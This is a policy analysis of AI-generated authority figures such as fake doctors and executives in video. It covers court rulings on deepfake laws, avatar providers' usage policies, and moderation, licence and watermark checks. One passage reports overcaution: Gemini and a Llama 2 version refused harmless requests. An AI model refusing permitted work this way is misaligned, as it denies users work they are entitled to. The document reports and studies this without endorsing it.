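Alito's question about truthful speech is also a useful test of a proposed limit. A ban on all generated doctors would affect dramas, teaching and accurate hospital videos, but a ban limited to passing off an invented doctor as real to sell a product would affect almost no valuable speech.

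Satire has had strong protection since *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine had published a mock Campari advertisement containing an invented, obscene interview with the preacher Jerry Falwell. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine, relying on the jury's finding that nobody could reasonably have understood the parody as describing actual facts.

Generative AI makes parodies easier to mistake for fact. In July 2024 Kohls posted a mock campaign video, labelled as a parody, that used an AI-generated copy of Kamala Harris's voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Newsom responded that manipulating a voice this way "should be illegal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. That September Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes.

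California's AB 2839 let anyone who received a "materially deceptive" election video sue the person who posted it. A video counted if it would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record and was reasonably likely to harm a candidate. The law allowed parody only with a notice in large type. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the law violated the First Amendment. The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections but found that a narrower law could have served that interest, such as one against lies about when and where to vote, or one that let only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue.

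Several of the judge's reasons concern satire. Ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' parodies for real recordings, so a definition based on what looks authentic covered them, despite the state's claims. At the hearing, the state's lawyer wouldn't take a position on whether the Harris video broke the law. The required notice would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and the judge wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". His order stops California from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs, but not against anyone else.

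The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes that users reported. The same judge blocked its enforcement against X and the video site Rumble on a different ground, that it conflicted with Section 230. The judge did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) gives X's account of the ruling for the appeal, which was still pending in March.

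On 30 January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii also struck down Hawaii's law, in *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), three days before the law was due to apply to this year's elections. The law's definition of deceptive media used the phrase "reasonable viewer or listener". The challengers were a satirical website and a local humorist, Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post a generated image of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". The court found that the law went well beyond defamation and fraud because it punished a mere risk of changing how people vote.

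Both states' laws failed even though they included a reasonable-person standard. The standard tested only whether people would think a recording was real, which doesn't separate satire from fraud well, because good satire can look real. The rulings would be less of an obstacle to a limit on synthetic authority figures in ads, because the speech would be commercial, the seller would profit from the lie, and a court could measure the buyer's loss. But a legislature that extended the limit to political videos, or let any viewer sue over one, would face the same problems.

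### Legitimate videos that a tool refuses

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so a provider can lawfully refuse to render a parody of a police chief or a training film about a negligent surgeon. The main protection for these uses is therefore the provider's judgment.

There is very little public evidence of how often providers get this wrong. There seems to be no well-documented case of a video tool refusing a legitimate drama, training film or satire because it showed an invented doctor, executive or official. Such refusals may still go unreported, since a customer who gets one will usually reword the script or try another tool, and has little reason to tell a journalist.

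Related tools have refused harmless requests. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it had produced historically inaccurate ones. Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan admitted that the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and had rejected some innocuous requests as sensitive. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues tested text models with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused many of them, while GPT-4 answered nearly all. The difference suggests that excessive refusals come from how a company sets up its system, and that the company can reduce them.

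In a training video that teaches staff to challenge senior colleagues, an AI-generated surgeon who orders the wrong dose may have the same face, coat and lines as one who gives dangerous advice on YouTube. A reviewer who sees only the script and the face can't tell them apart, so approving the training video requires knowing who ordered it and where it will be shown.

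## What the providers' policies allow

A provider can usually find out more than an outside reviewer about who ordered a video, because the customer has an account and sometimes a contract. The provider also sets the terms for using a face. For synthetic authority figures, the most important terms cover whether the figure may claim a title or a named post, promote health products, or appear in paid ads, whether business customers get exceptions, and whether the video needs a label.

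### Synthesia

Synthesia, the London company whose actors turned up in the Burkina Faso and Venezuela videos, has unusually detailed rules. Fortune (2025) reported that it had more than 65,000 customers, including over 70% of the Fortune 100, and that they mostly made training videos and internal announcements. It offered about 250 stock avatars. Customers must follow an acceptable use policy, and help articles explain how the company applies it. Synthesia doesn't date the policy, so a customer whose video it rejects can't easily show which wording applied at the time.

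Its clearest rule on invented executives is in a help article. According to Diaz-Gomes's *Impersonation*, a stock avatar may not say "I'm Steve Micham, CEO of Capital Markets," but it may say "Hi, I'm here representing [Company Name] today." A reviewer can apply the rule by reading the sentence, without checking whether a real Steve Micham exists. The rule covers the kind of misuse that produced "Archie", the crypto chief executive with a Synthesia actor's face.

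The suggested replacement, in which an avatar is "here representing" a company, seems to break another Synthesia rule. According to Farley's *Why can't I use stock avatars for my content?*, stock avatars can't represent a particular organisation, endorse products or act as spokespersons.

The impersonation article doesn't mention professional titles. A stock avatar introduced as "Dr L, a dermatologist" would probably still break it, because customers may not present an avatar as a real person. The article also bans claims of false personal experience. "I've tried this myself and it really works" has to become "Many users report that this approach has made a real difference for them." The change removes the false personal experience, but the new sentence is a factual claim about customers, which the antifungal seller with two one-star reviews couldn't have supported.

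The health rules depend on the type of avatar. Diaz-Gomes's *Disagreeable Content* lets any customer use a stock avatar to explain anatomy, common diseases or over-the-counter medicines, as long as it gives no advice on diagnosis or treatment. A video about a clinic's results or the use of a prescription drug normally needs a custom avatar. No avatar may promote prescription drugs, promise a miracle cure or encourage people to distrust conventional treatment. This last ban would cover a video urging viewers to give up their heart medication.

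Synthesia gives wide exceptions to customers on its enterprise plan, which it sells to large organisations. They may use stock avatars for most of the restricted medical topics and to promote health products or a clinic's treatments, but not for medical testimonials, whether from patients or professionals. A pharmacy chain could therefore have a stock avatar explain what its antifungal gel contains, but the avatar couldn't claim to prescribe the gel to patients.

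Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* has a much broader exception. It bans impersonating a person or organisation, or misrepresenting an affiliation, in a way likely to mislead the audience, but only "where such content is produced by non-enterprise Service plans". Read literally, this leaves enterprise customers free to impersonate people. Another clause lets only enterprise customers use a stock avatar in a way that makes viewers think the actor has a particular medical condition or political view.

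Synthesia almost certainly did not mean to let big companies deceive the public, since the same policy bans fraud and elder abuse on every plan and requires all customers to obey the law. But the exemption removes the impersonation clause, which is easier to apply than the fraud ban. Synthesia needs evidence of fraud to apply the ban, whereas the clause requires only that a video be likely to mislead.

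Synthesia's acceptable use policy requires customers to get the company's written consent before using a stock avatar in paid or boosted social media ads. According to Farley's *Synthesia Video Licensing*, customers may use the avatars in unpaid posts on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and in product videos on their own websites. The distinction matters to actors, who may lose work with other brands after appearing in a large ad campaign, but it matters much less to viewers. The diabetic who halved his blood pressure pills, for example, was following an ordinary YouTube channel rather than a paid ad.

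According to Synthesia's *Content Moderation FAQs*, the limits on stock avatars still apply if a video carries a disclaimer or stays inside the company. However, the acceptable use policy is not meant to restrict clearly labelled training and role-play if "a reasonable viewer would understand" that the scenario doesn't describe a real person's identity, role or endorsement. The two rules are compatible if a label permits a fictional role but doesn't lift the limits on topics. In that case, a stock avatar could play a rude manager in a labelled exercise, but a scene in which a surgeon orders the wrong dose might need a custom avatar or an enterprise plan.

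Synthesia's rules restrict satire more than they need to. Customers may parody public figures, but not with a stock avatar, and political satire also requires an enterprise plan, which a satirist working alone is unlikely to buy.

### Synthesia's avatars with no actor

Synthesia also sells avatars that no actor sat for, some from its library and others made to order. Synthesia's *Synthetic Avatars* offers to produce one within seven days from a brief that gives its gender, age range, ethnicity, clothes and hair, and lists "light-touch moderation" among the benefits. Customers may use the made-to-order avatars in paid ads and for some topics that stock avatars can't cover, such as insurance plans and legal services. Farley's licensing article bans "Synthetic" avatars from all paid promotion, but this presumably refers to the library ones.

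The impersonation article is also more lenient with synthetic avatars. It lists "Hi, I'm Judy, the Principal Manager at Bosch" as acceptable for a personal, studio or synthetic avatar. The avatar is supposed to represent a real employee, but it's hard to see how an avatar that depicts nobody could be "of that person". If no Judy works at Bosch, the line is as false as Steve Micham's, and viewers can't tell the difference. Synthesia advises customers not to present a synthetic avatar as a real person, but Judy's introduction does that.

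A reasonable defence of the lighter moderation is that Synthesia knows who is buying, because a customer who wants a made-to-order avatar has to submit a brief, talk to its staff and approve a demonstration video. That process might put off a seller with no postal address. But at this stage the staff approve the figure's appearance, and the customer can write new scripts for it afterwards.

### HeyGen and D-ID

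HeyGen, an American competitor, has a shorter policy that took effect on 25 July 2024. The policy bans avatars of real people without their explicit consent, avatars that look under 18, scams, and false health information (HeyGen, 2024). It has no express rule on invented professionals.

Two HeyGen clauses come close to banning invented professionals and officials. One bans avatars that display "deceptive imagery, including through likenesses, symbols, or insignia". That wording fits a generated police officer with a badge well. It fits a white coat less well, since a coat isn't an insignia, though HeyGen could decide that the picture as a whole is deceptive. The other clause forbids using a voice for "false endorsement". The man in blue falsely endorses the antifungal pen, because nobody with medical training stands behind his advice. But the clause is among rules about cloning voices with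 permission, so many customers would read it as a ban only on making a real person appear to recommend something.

HeyGen also has a commercial interest in generated doctors. Its *Make medical topics easier to understand and improve healthcare education* advertises an AI doctor avatar "with a choice of outfits" and promises hospitals that customised avatars will add credibility to their videos. HeyGen's *Doctor Video Maker* suggests adding a clinic's logo and colours to help promote the clinic. HeyGen bases the avatars in its public library on actors and models who gave their authorisation, and it lets customers use these avatars commercially. Its Facebook ad tool can turn a product page link into a batch of finished ads, and HeyGen leaves the final check to the customer.

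Each of these products has honest uses, such as a clinic's video in which a presenter in scrubs explains how to prepare for a blood test. But a supplement seller can use the same products to get an AI-generated doctor, a script and a set of ads from one company. HeyGen's policy clearly prohibits this only if the health claim is false or the doctor is a copy of a real person.

In its *Pledge for the ethical use of synthetic media* (January 2024), D-ID, an Israeli company that animates photographs of faces, promises to work towards an industry-wide system for tracking synthetic media. Until one exists, the company says it will work to ensure that all uses of its technology are "clearly marked or understood as synthetic". A version from June of that year (D-ID, 2024) adds that the company won't knowingly license its platform to political parties or arms manufacturers.

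No other avatar company discussed here makes a broader promise on labelling than D-ID. But D-ID did not make the promise a rule for its customers, and the wording "understood as" would let a seller argue that viewers can see for themselves that a figure is generated. The pledge also doesn't cover what a figure may claim to be.

D-ID uses an outside moderation tool to look for famous people in the photographs customers upload. Customers on its Advanced plan or higher can ask its legal team to review a blocked image, after a short verification process. The search for famous people does not stop customers from using an invented doctor, because an invented doctor isn't famous.

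### Services built for advertising

MakeUGC is named after "user-generated content", the advertising trade's term for ads that look like a customer's own phone video. Its *Custom Avatar Policy* (2025), in force since 11 July 2025, covers real and fictional identities. It prohibits false or misleading content and "misrepresenting AI-generated avatars as real individuals". As written, this is one of the strongest rules any provider has. Dr L breaks it, and so would a video of the invented couple who supposedly ran the Birmingham jewellery shop.

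The same web page advertises an "AI avatar testimonial maker for nutrition coaches", an "automated customer testimonial AI" and video ads for healthcare brands. Such a testimonial breaks MakeUGC's own policy unless there is a real customer behind it. Under the policy, the buyer must obey the law on advertising and AI disclosure and cover MakeUGC's losses if someone sues. MakeUGC does not guarantee that avatars are suitable for testimonials, and it caps its own liability at £100 or the buyer's last 12 months of fees, whichever is greater.

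Invideo makes general marketing videos as well as ads. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, forbids customers to misrepresent an endorsement by another person or organisation if the relevant audience is reasonably likely to be misled. Invideo could apply this rule to a dermatologist who doesn't exist, though a seller could object that such a dermatologist isn't "another person". In *Barnow*, which doesn't bind Invideo, the US Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning about a bookseller who claimed to hold a government job that didn't exist.

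Invideo explicitly bars customers from falsely suggesting that a performer in its stock footage endorses their product, and from making misleading deepfakes of real people, even as parody. It is therefore stricter than Synthesia on satire of a real governor, but it is unclear whether its rules allow an invented doctor.

TikTok sells ad space and also supplies avatars for ads. 404 Media reported in 2024 that the company's Symphony tool offered ready-made avatars, produced from video of paid actors and licensed for commercial use. When it launched the tool, TikTok said that it would label the results as AI-generated. Because TikTok runs both the tool and the site, it can add the label itself without relying on the advertiser.

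### General video generators

Video generators such as Google's Veo, Runway's models and Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, can create a person from a written description. Their providers therefore have less reason to write rules around licensed actors, and some of them address deception more directly.

Google's December 2024 prohibited use policy for generative AI bans misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas, such as health, finance, government services and law, when the user intends to deceive. That covers Dr L and a generated Medicare adviser, though perhaps not the invented owner of a jewellery shop. Google can make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, which leaves room for a hospital drama. Because it requires intent, the rule is narrower than American deception law, but a seller who scripts "I'm Dr L" for a character he has just made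 up will struggle to deny that he meant to deceive. The policy didn't prevent the antifungal ads, which were made or edited with Google's tools.

OpenAI regulates the advice, not the speaker's identity. Its October 2025 usage policies forbid using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule applies more readily to a chatbot with a doctor's face than to an ad, which gives everyone the same advice.

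Hedra, which makes talking characters, covers invented people more explicitly. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) bars customers from creating "fake personas" to mislead others about where content comes from. But the clause treats fake personas as another name for deepfakes and applies only where the customer acts "without consent or legal right". Someone selling pills through a generated doctor could argue that no one's consent was needed because the doctor is invented.

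ElevenLabs, whose synthetic voices many video makers use, prohibits cloning a voice without permission and impersonating people deceptively. These rules focus on real speakers. The cloning rule doesn't cover a new voice that a customer designs for a made-up cardiologist.

Since September 2025, China has required companies that offer the public there tools to generate realistic faces or voices to put a visible label on the output and add provenance data to the file. They must also explain the labelling method in their user agreements. A provider may supply a video without the visible label if the customer asks for one and the agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep a record of the customer for at least six months. This record makes it possible to find out who removed the label, which would have helped in the case of the antifungal seller.

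### The rules compared

The table compares the companies whose customers mainly make videos with presenters. "No rule" means the policy doesn't address the question, so only general bans on fraud and illegal activity apply.

| | Synthesia, stock avatar | Synthesia, made-to-order synthetic avatar | HeyGen | D-ID | MakeUGC | Invideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of policy | Undated | Undated | July 2024 | June 2024 (pledge) | July 2025 | July 2026 |
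| May the figure claim a title such as "Dr"? | No rule on titles, but it may not pose as a real person | No rule on titles, but customers should not present it as a real person | No rule | No rule | Not if shown as a real individual | No rule on titles, but no misleading endorsements |
| May it claim a named post? | No | Yes, in Synthesia's "Judy" example | No rule | No rule | Not if shown as a real individual | Not if it misleads people about an affiliation |
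| May it promote health products? | Enterprise plans only, without testimonials | No separate rule | No rule on products, but no false health information | No rule | No rule on products, but no misleading content | No rule on products, but no deceptive video |
| May it appear in paid ads? | Only with Synthesia's written consent | Yes | Yes | No rule | Yes | No rule |
| Do business customers get exceptions? | Yes, on health, impersonation and other topics | None stated | None stated | Yes, higher plans can request a review of blocked images | None stated | None stated |
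| Must the video carry an AI label? | Encouraged, and needed for role-play | Left to the customer's own disclosure policy | No rule | D-ID aims for videos to be marked or understood as synthetic | Left to the customer and the law | Only for interactive agents, where law or industry standards require it |

A company with a "no rule" entry may still object to fake doctors. HeyGen can remove any video it judges deceptive, and Invideo asks customers to act in good faith wherever its policy doesn't cover a use. But customers can't tell beforehand from the policy whether a generated pharmacist may recommend a vitamin, and an investigator who reports the video can't cite a clause that it breaks.

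### Whom the rules protect

Most of the specific rules protect the person whose face or voice is in the video. Customers need Vmaker AI's written consent to use its stock avatars in paid social media content or to show one suffering from a medical condition. Colossyan's *Acceptable Use Policy* adds restrictions for avatars because they come from real people, whose likenesses the company licenses. Captions' *AI Creators Terms and Conditions* forbids deceptive content about another person without that person's permission. That rule doesn't cover an invented doctor, because the deception isn't about a particular person.

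Synthesia says in its moderation FAQs that it wants to keep its avatars from being associated with topics that may not suit their intended use. It tells actors that its moderation is meant to keep their likenesses out of inappropriate videos, and it deletes the avatars of actors who opt out. Synthesia's *Which avatar type is right for me?* attributes the ban on promotional videos with stock avatars to "legal restrictions" and recommends synthetic avatars because they have "no consent risks".

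Synthesia's limits seem meant mainly to protect actors, since it relaxes them for faces with no actor behind them, even though an invented presenter misleads people just as easily. Viewers get some protection as a side effect, because a stock avatar that can't endorse products can't be used to sell a useless gel. That protection shrinks when a seller switches to an invented figure, and likeness law already gives sellers a reason to switch.

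Providers have sensible reasons to protect the person on screen before the viewer. Actors know which company holds their contract and can complain to it or leave, and a stock library needs to keep its actors. A viewer who buys a bad supplement rarely learns which software made the ad. The law gives providers another reason, since real people can sue when their faces are used without permission, while a provider seldom has to answer for a customer's invented doctor.

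Consent is also easier to check than a qualification. A provider can ask the person depicted to record a short statement, then compare the face in the recording with the one in the video. To check that someone is a doctor, it might have to search registers in dozens of countries, distinguish between doctors who share a name, and recognize when "Dr" refers to a PhD. It would also have to guess whether the script was for an ad or a play.

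This argument is strong for custom avatars but weak for stock and synthetic ones, which the provider already knows have no medical licence. The provider still needs to find out whether the customer is making fiction, a training exercise or an honest explainer, or whether a real doctor approved the words. Synthesia does something similar when it rejects Steve Micham without trying to verify his job title.

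Authority is also part of what these companies sell. Diaz-Gomes's *Avatar Policy Foundation* advises customers to choose avatars by "role & authority", such as a leader or an expert, so that the presenter is credible enough for the message. It also suggests that customers set their own standards to prevent scripts that misrepresent people or roles. This is good advice for a bank whose compliance director has approved her own avatar, but it doesn't restrain a seller who chose an expert avatar in order to misrepresent a role. A flat ban on doctor avatars would be awkward for HeyGen in particular, because it would have to drop a product that hospitals can use honestly.

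Providers also have commercial reasons to make exceptions for business customers. A large organisation signs a contract, pays more and has a reputation to lose, so trusting it is less risky. Many such customers have uses that the general rules forbid, such as training a drug company's sales staff. But a company's size is poor evidence that its ads are honest. Fake doctors have promoted the products of companies as large as Kilo grupė and Medvi, which could presumably have afforded enterprise plans. An exception for a hospital describing its own treatments would be easier to defend than one for anyone who buys the most expensive subscription.

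Providers also find vague terms such as "deceptive" and "misleading" convenient because sellers keep inventing new tricks, and a list of banned phrases would soon be out of date. *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation* summarizes the company's case study for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that sets guidelines on synthetic media, and mentions "challenging gray-area cases". General terms let a company decide such cases one at a time, but they also let it ignore a profitable one without breaking its own policy.

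A provider that adopts a strict rule alone may lose customers without protecting viewers, because a seller who can't get an AI-generated dermatologist from Synthesia can take the same script to another service and make much the same ad. Synthesia can accept that loss more easily than a company that depends on social media advertising, because most Synthesia customers make training videos and would rather their staff didn't recognise the presenter from an ad for a health product.

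## Ways to enforce a limit

A provider that adopts a strict rule still has to find the videos that break it. Before rendering a video, it can check who the customer is, whose face the video uses and what the script claims. Afterwards it can mark the file, and the platform that sells the ad space can refuse the ad. Most of these checks already exist somewhere, but companies designed them for other purposes, such as protecting actors or catching clones of celebrities.

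### The customer, the face and the licence

An identity check ties an account to a real person or company. Banks do this under "know your customer" rules, and a video provider could ask for a passport or a company registration number. In 2022 Synthesia told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that it intended to add such checks to its sign-up process as it grew. Voica (2025), Synthesia's head of corporate affairs and policy, writes in *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* that the company limits political and news-like videos to enterprise customers with custom avatars, who go through extensive security checks first.

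Identity checks mainly stop sellers who need to stay anonymous, such as the antifungal seller with no postal address. They also make bans harder to evade, because a provider that doesn't know who held a closed account can't easily stop that person from opening another. Synthesia closed 787 accounts for repeated violations in 2025 (Voica, 2026, *Why we're partnering with Cinder*). But the checks don't stop a company that is willing to give its name. Kilo grupė, whose network advertised with fake doctors, is a well-known Lithuanian business. Some fake-doctor accounts on Instagram had Meta's blue badge, so even that doesn't guarantee a real doctor. Identity checks also burden honest users who lack the right documents or have reasons to stay anonymous. Anthony Novak, who was arrested over a parody of his local police department, might have hesitated to publish it if he'd had to upload a passport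 first.

Consent checks on custom avatars compare the face in the customer's footage with the one in a recorded statement of consent. This stops people from casually cloning a real cardiologist, and it takes an honest user a few minutes. The recording isn't conclusive proof, because fraudsters already use deepfakes to get past facial and voice recognition, as Luxembourg's media regulator notes (ALIA, 2026).

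A consent check can't catch an invented doctor, because she isn't a copy of a real person. Since this spring, Synthesia's customers have been able to design likenesses with other companies' AI image models. Voica (2026), in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*, says that Synthesia therefore depends more on those companies' own checks, which block attempts to copy a real person without consent. Dr L would pass these checks even if they worked as intended.

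A licence check would catch AI-generated doctors whose scripts no real doctor has seen. When a script gives an avatar a medical title, the provider could ask the customer to name the licensed doctor responsible for the advice, look that doctor up in the public register, and contact them to confirm that they approved the script. Avatar providers don't seem to do this. Diaz-Gomes explains that a Synthesia customer whose script breaks the impersonation rule can reword it or switch to another type of avatar, but the options don't include proving that the title is real.

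Licence checks are workable on a fairly large scale. Since 2022, YouTube has let American doctors and nurses get a label on their health videos once it has confirmed their licences. The scheme is voluntary, so a channel without the label may belong to a doctor who never applied. A compulsory check would be slower and more annoying. A clinic in a country without a searchable register might wait days for approval, and a hospital drama has no licensed doctor to name. The check would also miss real doctors who put their authority behind bad advice, and the German hospital doctor behind "Dr. kim Bado" would have passed it easily.

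### Screening the script

Synthesia's main safeguard is checking each script before rendering the video. Most platforms instead host a video first and remove it if someone complains.

Synthesia's Script Remediation Guidance highlights passages that might cause trouble while the customer is still writing, and explains why. It is always on for smaller plans but off by default for enterprise customers, according to Farley, in *How does Script Remediation Guidance work in Synthesia?* When the customer clicks "Generate", classifiers (programs that sort scripts into acceptable and unacceptable) compare the script with the company's policies. Synthesia trained them on its own past decisions. Software passes uncertain cases to a human moderator. If the moderator approves the script, the customer gets the video. Otherwise the customer gets a notice and an email with a general reason, and can appeal.

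Synthesia changed this system twice in 2026. In April it acknowledged that its first automated checks were deliberately strict and had blocked some legitimate videos. Customers can now edit and resubmit a rejected video, where previously they lost the whole video and sometimes its earlier versions. In June the company brought in Cinder, which makes moderation software. Voica describes an AI agent that reviews every decision the classifiers make, gathers context, and calls in a person only when the case needs judgement. Human moderators' decisions then become training material. The system should improve at whatever the moderators do well, but it will also learn their mistakes.

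Script screening works best on explicit claims, such as "I'm Dr L, a dermatologist" or "I'm Steve Micham, CEO of Capital Markets". It misses visual cues, such as a white coat or a clinic in the background. A provider can partly solve this because it knows which avatar the customer picked and how that avatar is dressed, so it could treat a white coat like the word "doctor" in the script. It still can't tell from a script whether accurate advice on antifungal gel, presented as a dermatologist's, came from a dermatologist.

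Enforcement burdens honest customers partly by confusing them. Farley explains in *How does Synthesia moderate content?* that the company can't always give full reasons for a rejection, because they would help people work around its policies. Synthesia also publishes lists of sentences that will pass, which conflicts less with withholding reasons than it may seem. A seller who replaces "I'm the CEO" with "I'm here representing the company" gets through the filter but has also dropped the false claim. Publishing an acceptable wording is risky only when that wording can itself deceive, as a claim about what "many users report" can.

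### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate screen will mostly flag honest scripts if abuse is rare. Suppose customers submit 100,000 scripts mentioning a clinician, and 1,000 of them are abusive. A screen that catches 90% of the abusive scripts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 900 abusive scripts and 4,950 honest ones, so about 15% of its flags would be correct.

Now suppose the provider applies the same screen only to scripts that also sell a health product. Of these 10,000 scripts, 900 are abusive.

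| | All scripts mentioning a clinician | Only those that also sell a health product |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts screened | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Abusive scripts among them | 1,000 | 900 |
| Abusive scripts flagged | 900 | 810 |
| Honest scripts flagged | 4,950 | 455 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 64% |
| Share of all 1,000 abusive scripts caught | 90% | 81% |

The screen's flags are right more often in the second case only because 9% of the scripts it receives are abusive instead of 1%. The narrower check misses 90 more abusive scripts but wrongly flags 4,495 fewer honest customers, or about 50 fewer for each extra miss. If a moderator needs ten minutes per flag, the narrower check cuts the work from 975 hours to 211.

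The numbers are invented, and the 81% is probably optimistic because it assumes sellers don't change their scripts once they know what triggers the check. Some of the worst cases also sell nothing in the script. For example, the narrower check could have missed many of the Whitmore channel's videos, because the channel could also earn money from views.

The broad screen's usefulness depends on what the provider does with flagged scripts. If the provider rejects them outright, it blocks 4,950 honest customers to stop 900 dishonest ones, which few companies would accept. If it only asks the customer who the doctor is, an honest clinic can answer in a few minutes, so flags that are right 15% of the time may be good enough. Checking everyone's licence would be a heavy burden, but a provider could do it only for flagged scripts that sell something.

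### Human review and appeal

Synthesia's figures for 2025 suggest that real flags are wrong about as often as those in the example. Automated tools reviewed about 11.6 million items and removed 841,957. Voica gives two totals for the items that went to human moderators, 382,792 and 441,086. The moderators removed 70,272 items, which is 18% of the first total or 16% of the second, compared with 17.5% in 2024. Roughly five in six items that reached a person were therefore acceptable. The comparison with the example is rough, because moderators also see appeals and the automated tools had already removed the obvious violations.

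Human moderators can tell whether a surgeon giving a dangerous order is in a training exercise or an ad, which classifiers do badly, but human review takes time. Farley, in *Guide to Content Moderation*, tells customers to contact support if a manual review lasts more than 24 hours and asks them not to resubmit the video in the meantime. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of items sent to moderators fell by 44%, while the number reviewed by automated tools rose by 77%. Customers get faster answers as a result, but humans decide a smaller share of cases.

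Appeals give some idea of how often Synthesia's moderation is wrong. The company reversed its decision in about 31% of the 12,450 appeals it handled in 2025, up from 21.5% of about 5,500 in 2024. Voica considers the 2025 share normal for a system that usually catches real violations but is sometimes wrong. The increase could mean that the automated checks made more mistakes or that moderators became more willing to admit them.

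The total number of mistakes is unknown because the 12,450 appeals cover only about 1.4% of the year's removals. Synthesia would have wrongly removed about 280,000 items if the other removals were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, and about 3,900 if none of the others were mistaken. The true number is presumably in between, and Synthesia could narrow the range by having moderators recheck a random sample of removals and publishing the result.

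Customer accounts are scarce. In a review on AWS's online marketplace, an unnamed customer complains that Synthesia rejected an overview of a clinical trial for investors as "medical advice". The customer says that the video gave no diagnosis or treatment guidance and that the moderators refused to reconsider. This is one side of a dispute, but a system that looks for medical language can be expected to make this kind of mistake. Synthesia also judges every version separately, so it may approve one video and reject a nearly identical one.

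HeyGen has a similar process but promises customers less. Automated tools scan material when a customer uploads or generates it, and moderators review what the tools flag. According to HeyGen's *Built with security, ethics, and safety at its core*, customers can appeal by email, but doing so "does not guarantee a response". In a help article, HeyGen suggests that customers who have trouble with moderation make an avatar of themselves, because such videos are more likely to pass. Synthesia gives similar advice. An avatar of the customer removes any doubt about consent, but it can still falsely present the customer as a doctor, for example if a supplement seller's avatar wears a white coat.

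### Tests of whether providers apply their rules

Outsiders have rarely tested these methods. In the best-known test of avatar tools, journalists at RTBF, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster, tried to make several kinds of harmful video for a 2026 programme on AI and scams. According to Synthesia, its own tool blocked clones of people who hadn't consented, political propaganda, racist material and crypto investment scams, while several rival tools produced all of them. The test was independent, but this summary of it comes from Synthesia, the company that did best. The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026) treats the result as independent validation.

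That summary doesn't cover invented doctors selling supplements. A tool that recognises crypto scams may still allow a video of a woman in scrubs recommending magnesium. Synthesia also cites a public test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the non-profit Humane Intelligence as confirming that its moderation works, but gives no failure rate.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested services in the related business of voice cloning in 2025. Four of the six let its researchers copy a voice from public audio without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. Typically, the customer only had to tick a box. Many synthetic media policies ban cloning without consent, but enforcement can vary greatly between services.

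A useful test of limits on synthetic authority figures would send the same scripts to every provider. Half would be abusive, such as an invented cardiologist telling viewers to stop taking statins, and half would be legitimate but similar, such as a drama scene with the same lines. Testers would record refusals of both, because otherwise a tool that refused everything would get a perfect score. They would also test each provider's cheapest and most expensive plans, since the written rules differ between them.

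### Labels and hidden marks

The provider can add a visible label after rendering the video. This is cheap, but it can spoil a parody, and it doesn't tell viewers whether a doctor stands behind the advice. The label is only useful for enforcement if the customer can't decline it. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, required large providers to offer customers a visible label as an option, and a seller with a fake doctor would decline it. As it stood in the summer, SB 1000, a bill amending the Act, would remove even that requirement. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1000* (2026) lists this among the bill's main changes.

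The Act's more important duty concerns hidden marks, which the customer doesn't choose. As California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* set it out before SB 1000, a provider must put four things into each generated image, video or sound recording, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date of creation
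- a unique identifier

The mark must also be very hard to remove, as far as is feasible. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to keep the marking working. The Act originally required a free public tool for reading the marks. The summer version of SB 1000 replaced this with a tool for verifying disclosures and added privacy limits.

Governor Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September, and it took effect at once. The original Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the new version covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A small service specialising in testimonial ads could easily have fewer than a million users and still supply many videos of fake doctors. The penalty is $5,000 per violation,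 and each day counts separately, so a single violation that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million. That would be a heavier burden for a small service than for a large one.

Provenance data helps people find out where a fake endorsement came from, as Google's watermark did with the antifungal ads, but doesn't prevent it. Nobody has to judge whether a face looks artificial. With a unique identifier, an investigator could also ask the provider about a particular video. A provider with good records could then find the account, close it and look for other videos by the same customer.

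The data can't be used to decide whether a video is honest, because a hospital's explainer and a scam made with the same tool would carry the same kind of mark. A missing mark doesn't show that a camera filmed the doctor either, since marks can disappear in ordinary handling, for example when a site compresses an upload. The legislature was aware of the problem, and TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* quotes the findings in SB 1000, which describe provenance technology as "still developing". The data places little burden on honest users as long as it identifies the tool and not the person. The Act separates information about the system from anything that could be traced to a particular user.

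### Downloadable models and later edits

The provider's checks apply only when a seller makes the video through a provider. Some companies and researchers publish AI models that anyone can download and run on their own computer, where no provider can close an account or review the script. ALIA's *Deepfakes* adds that easy-to-use apps are often built on open-source software, so a seller doesn't need the skill to run a model directly.

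From 1 January 2027, California will bar sites that offer generative systems for download from knowingly offering one that fails to add the required hidden marks (California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025)). The rule should make the most popular versions of a model traceable. It has less effect on someone who alters a model after downloading it, and a host isn't liable if it doesn't know that a system fails to add the marks.

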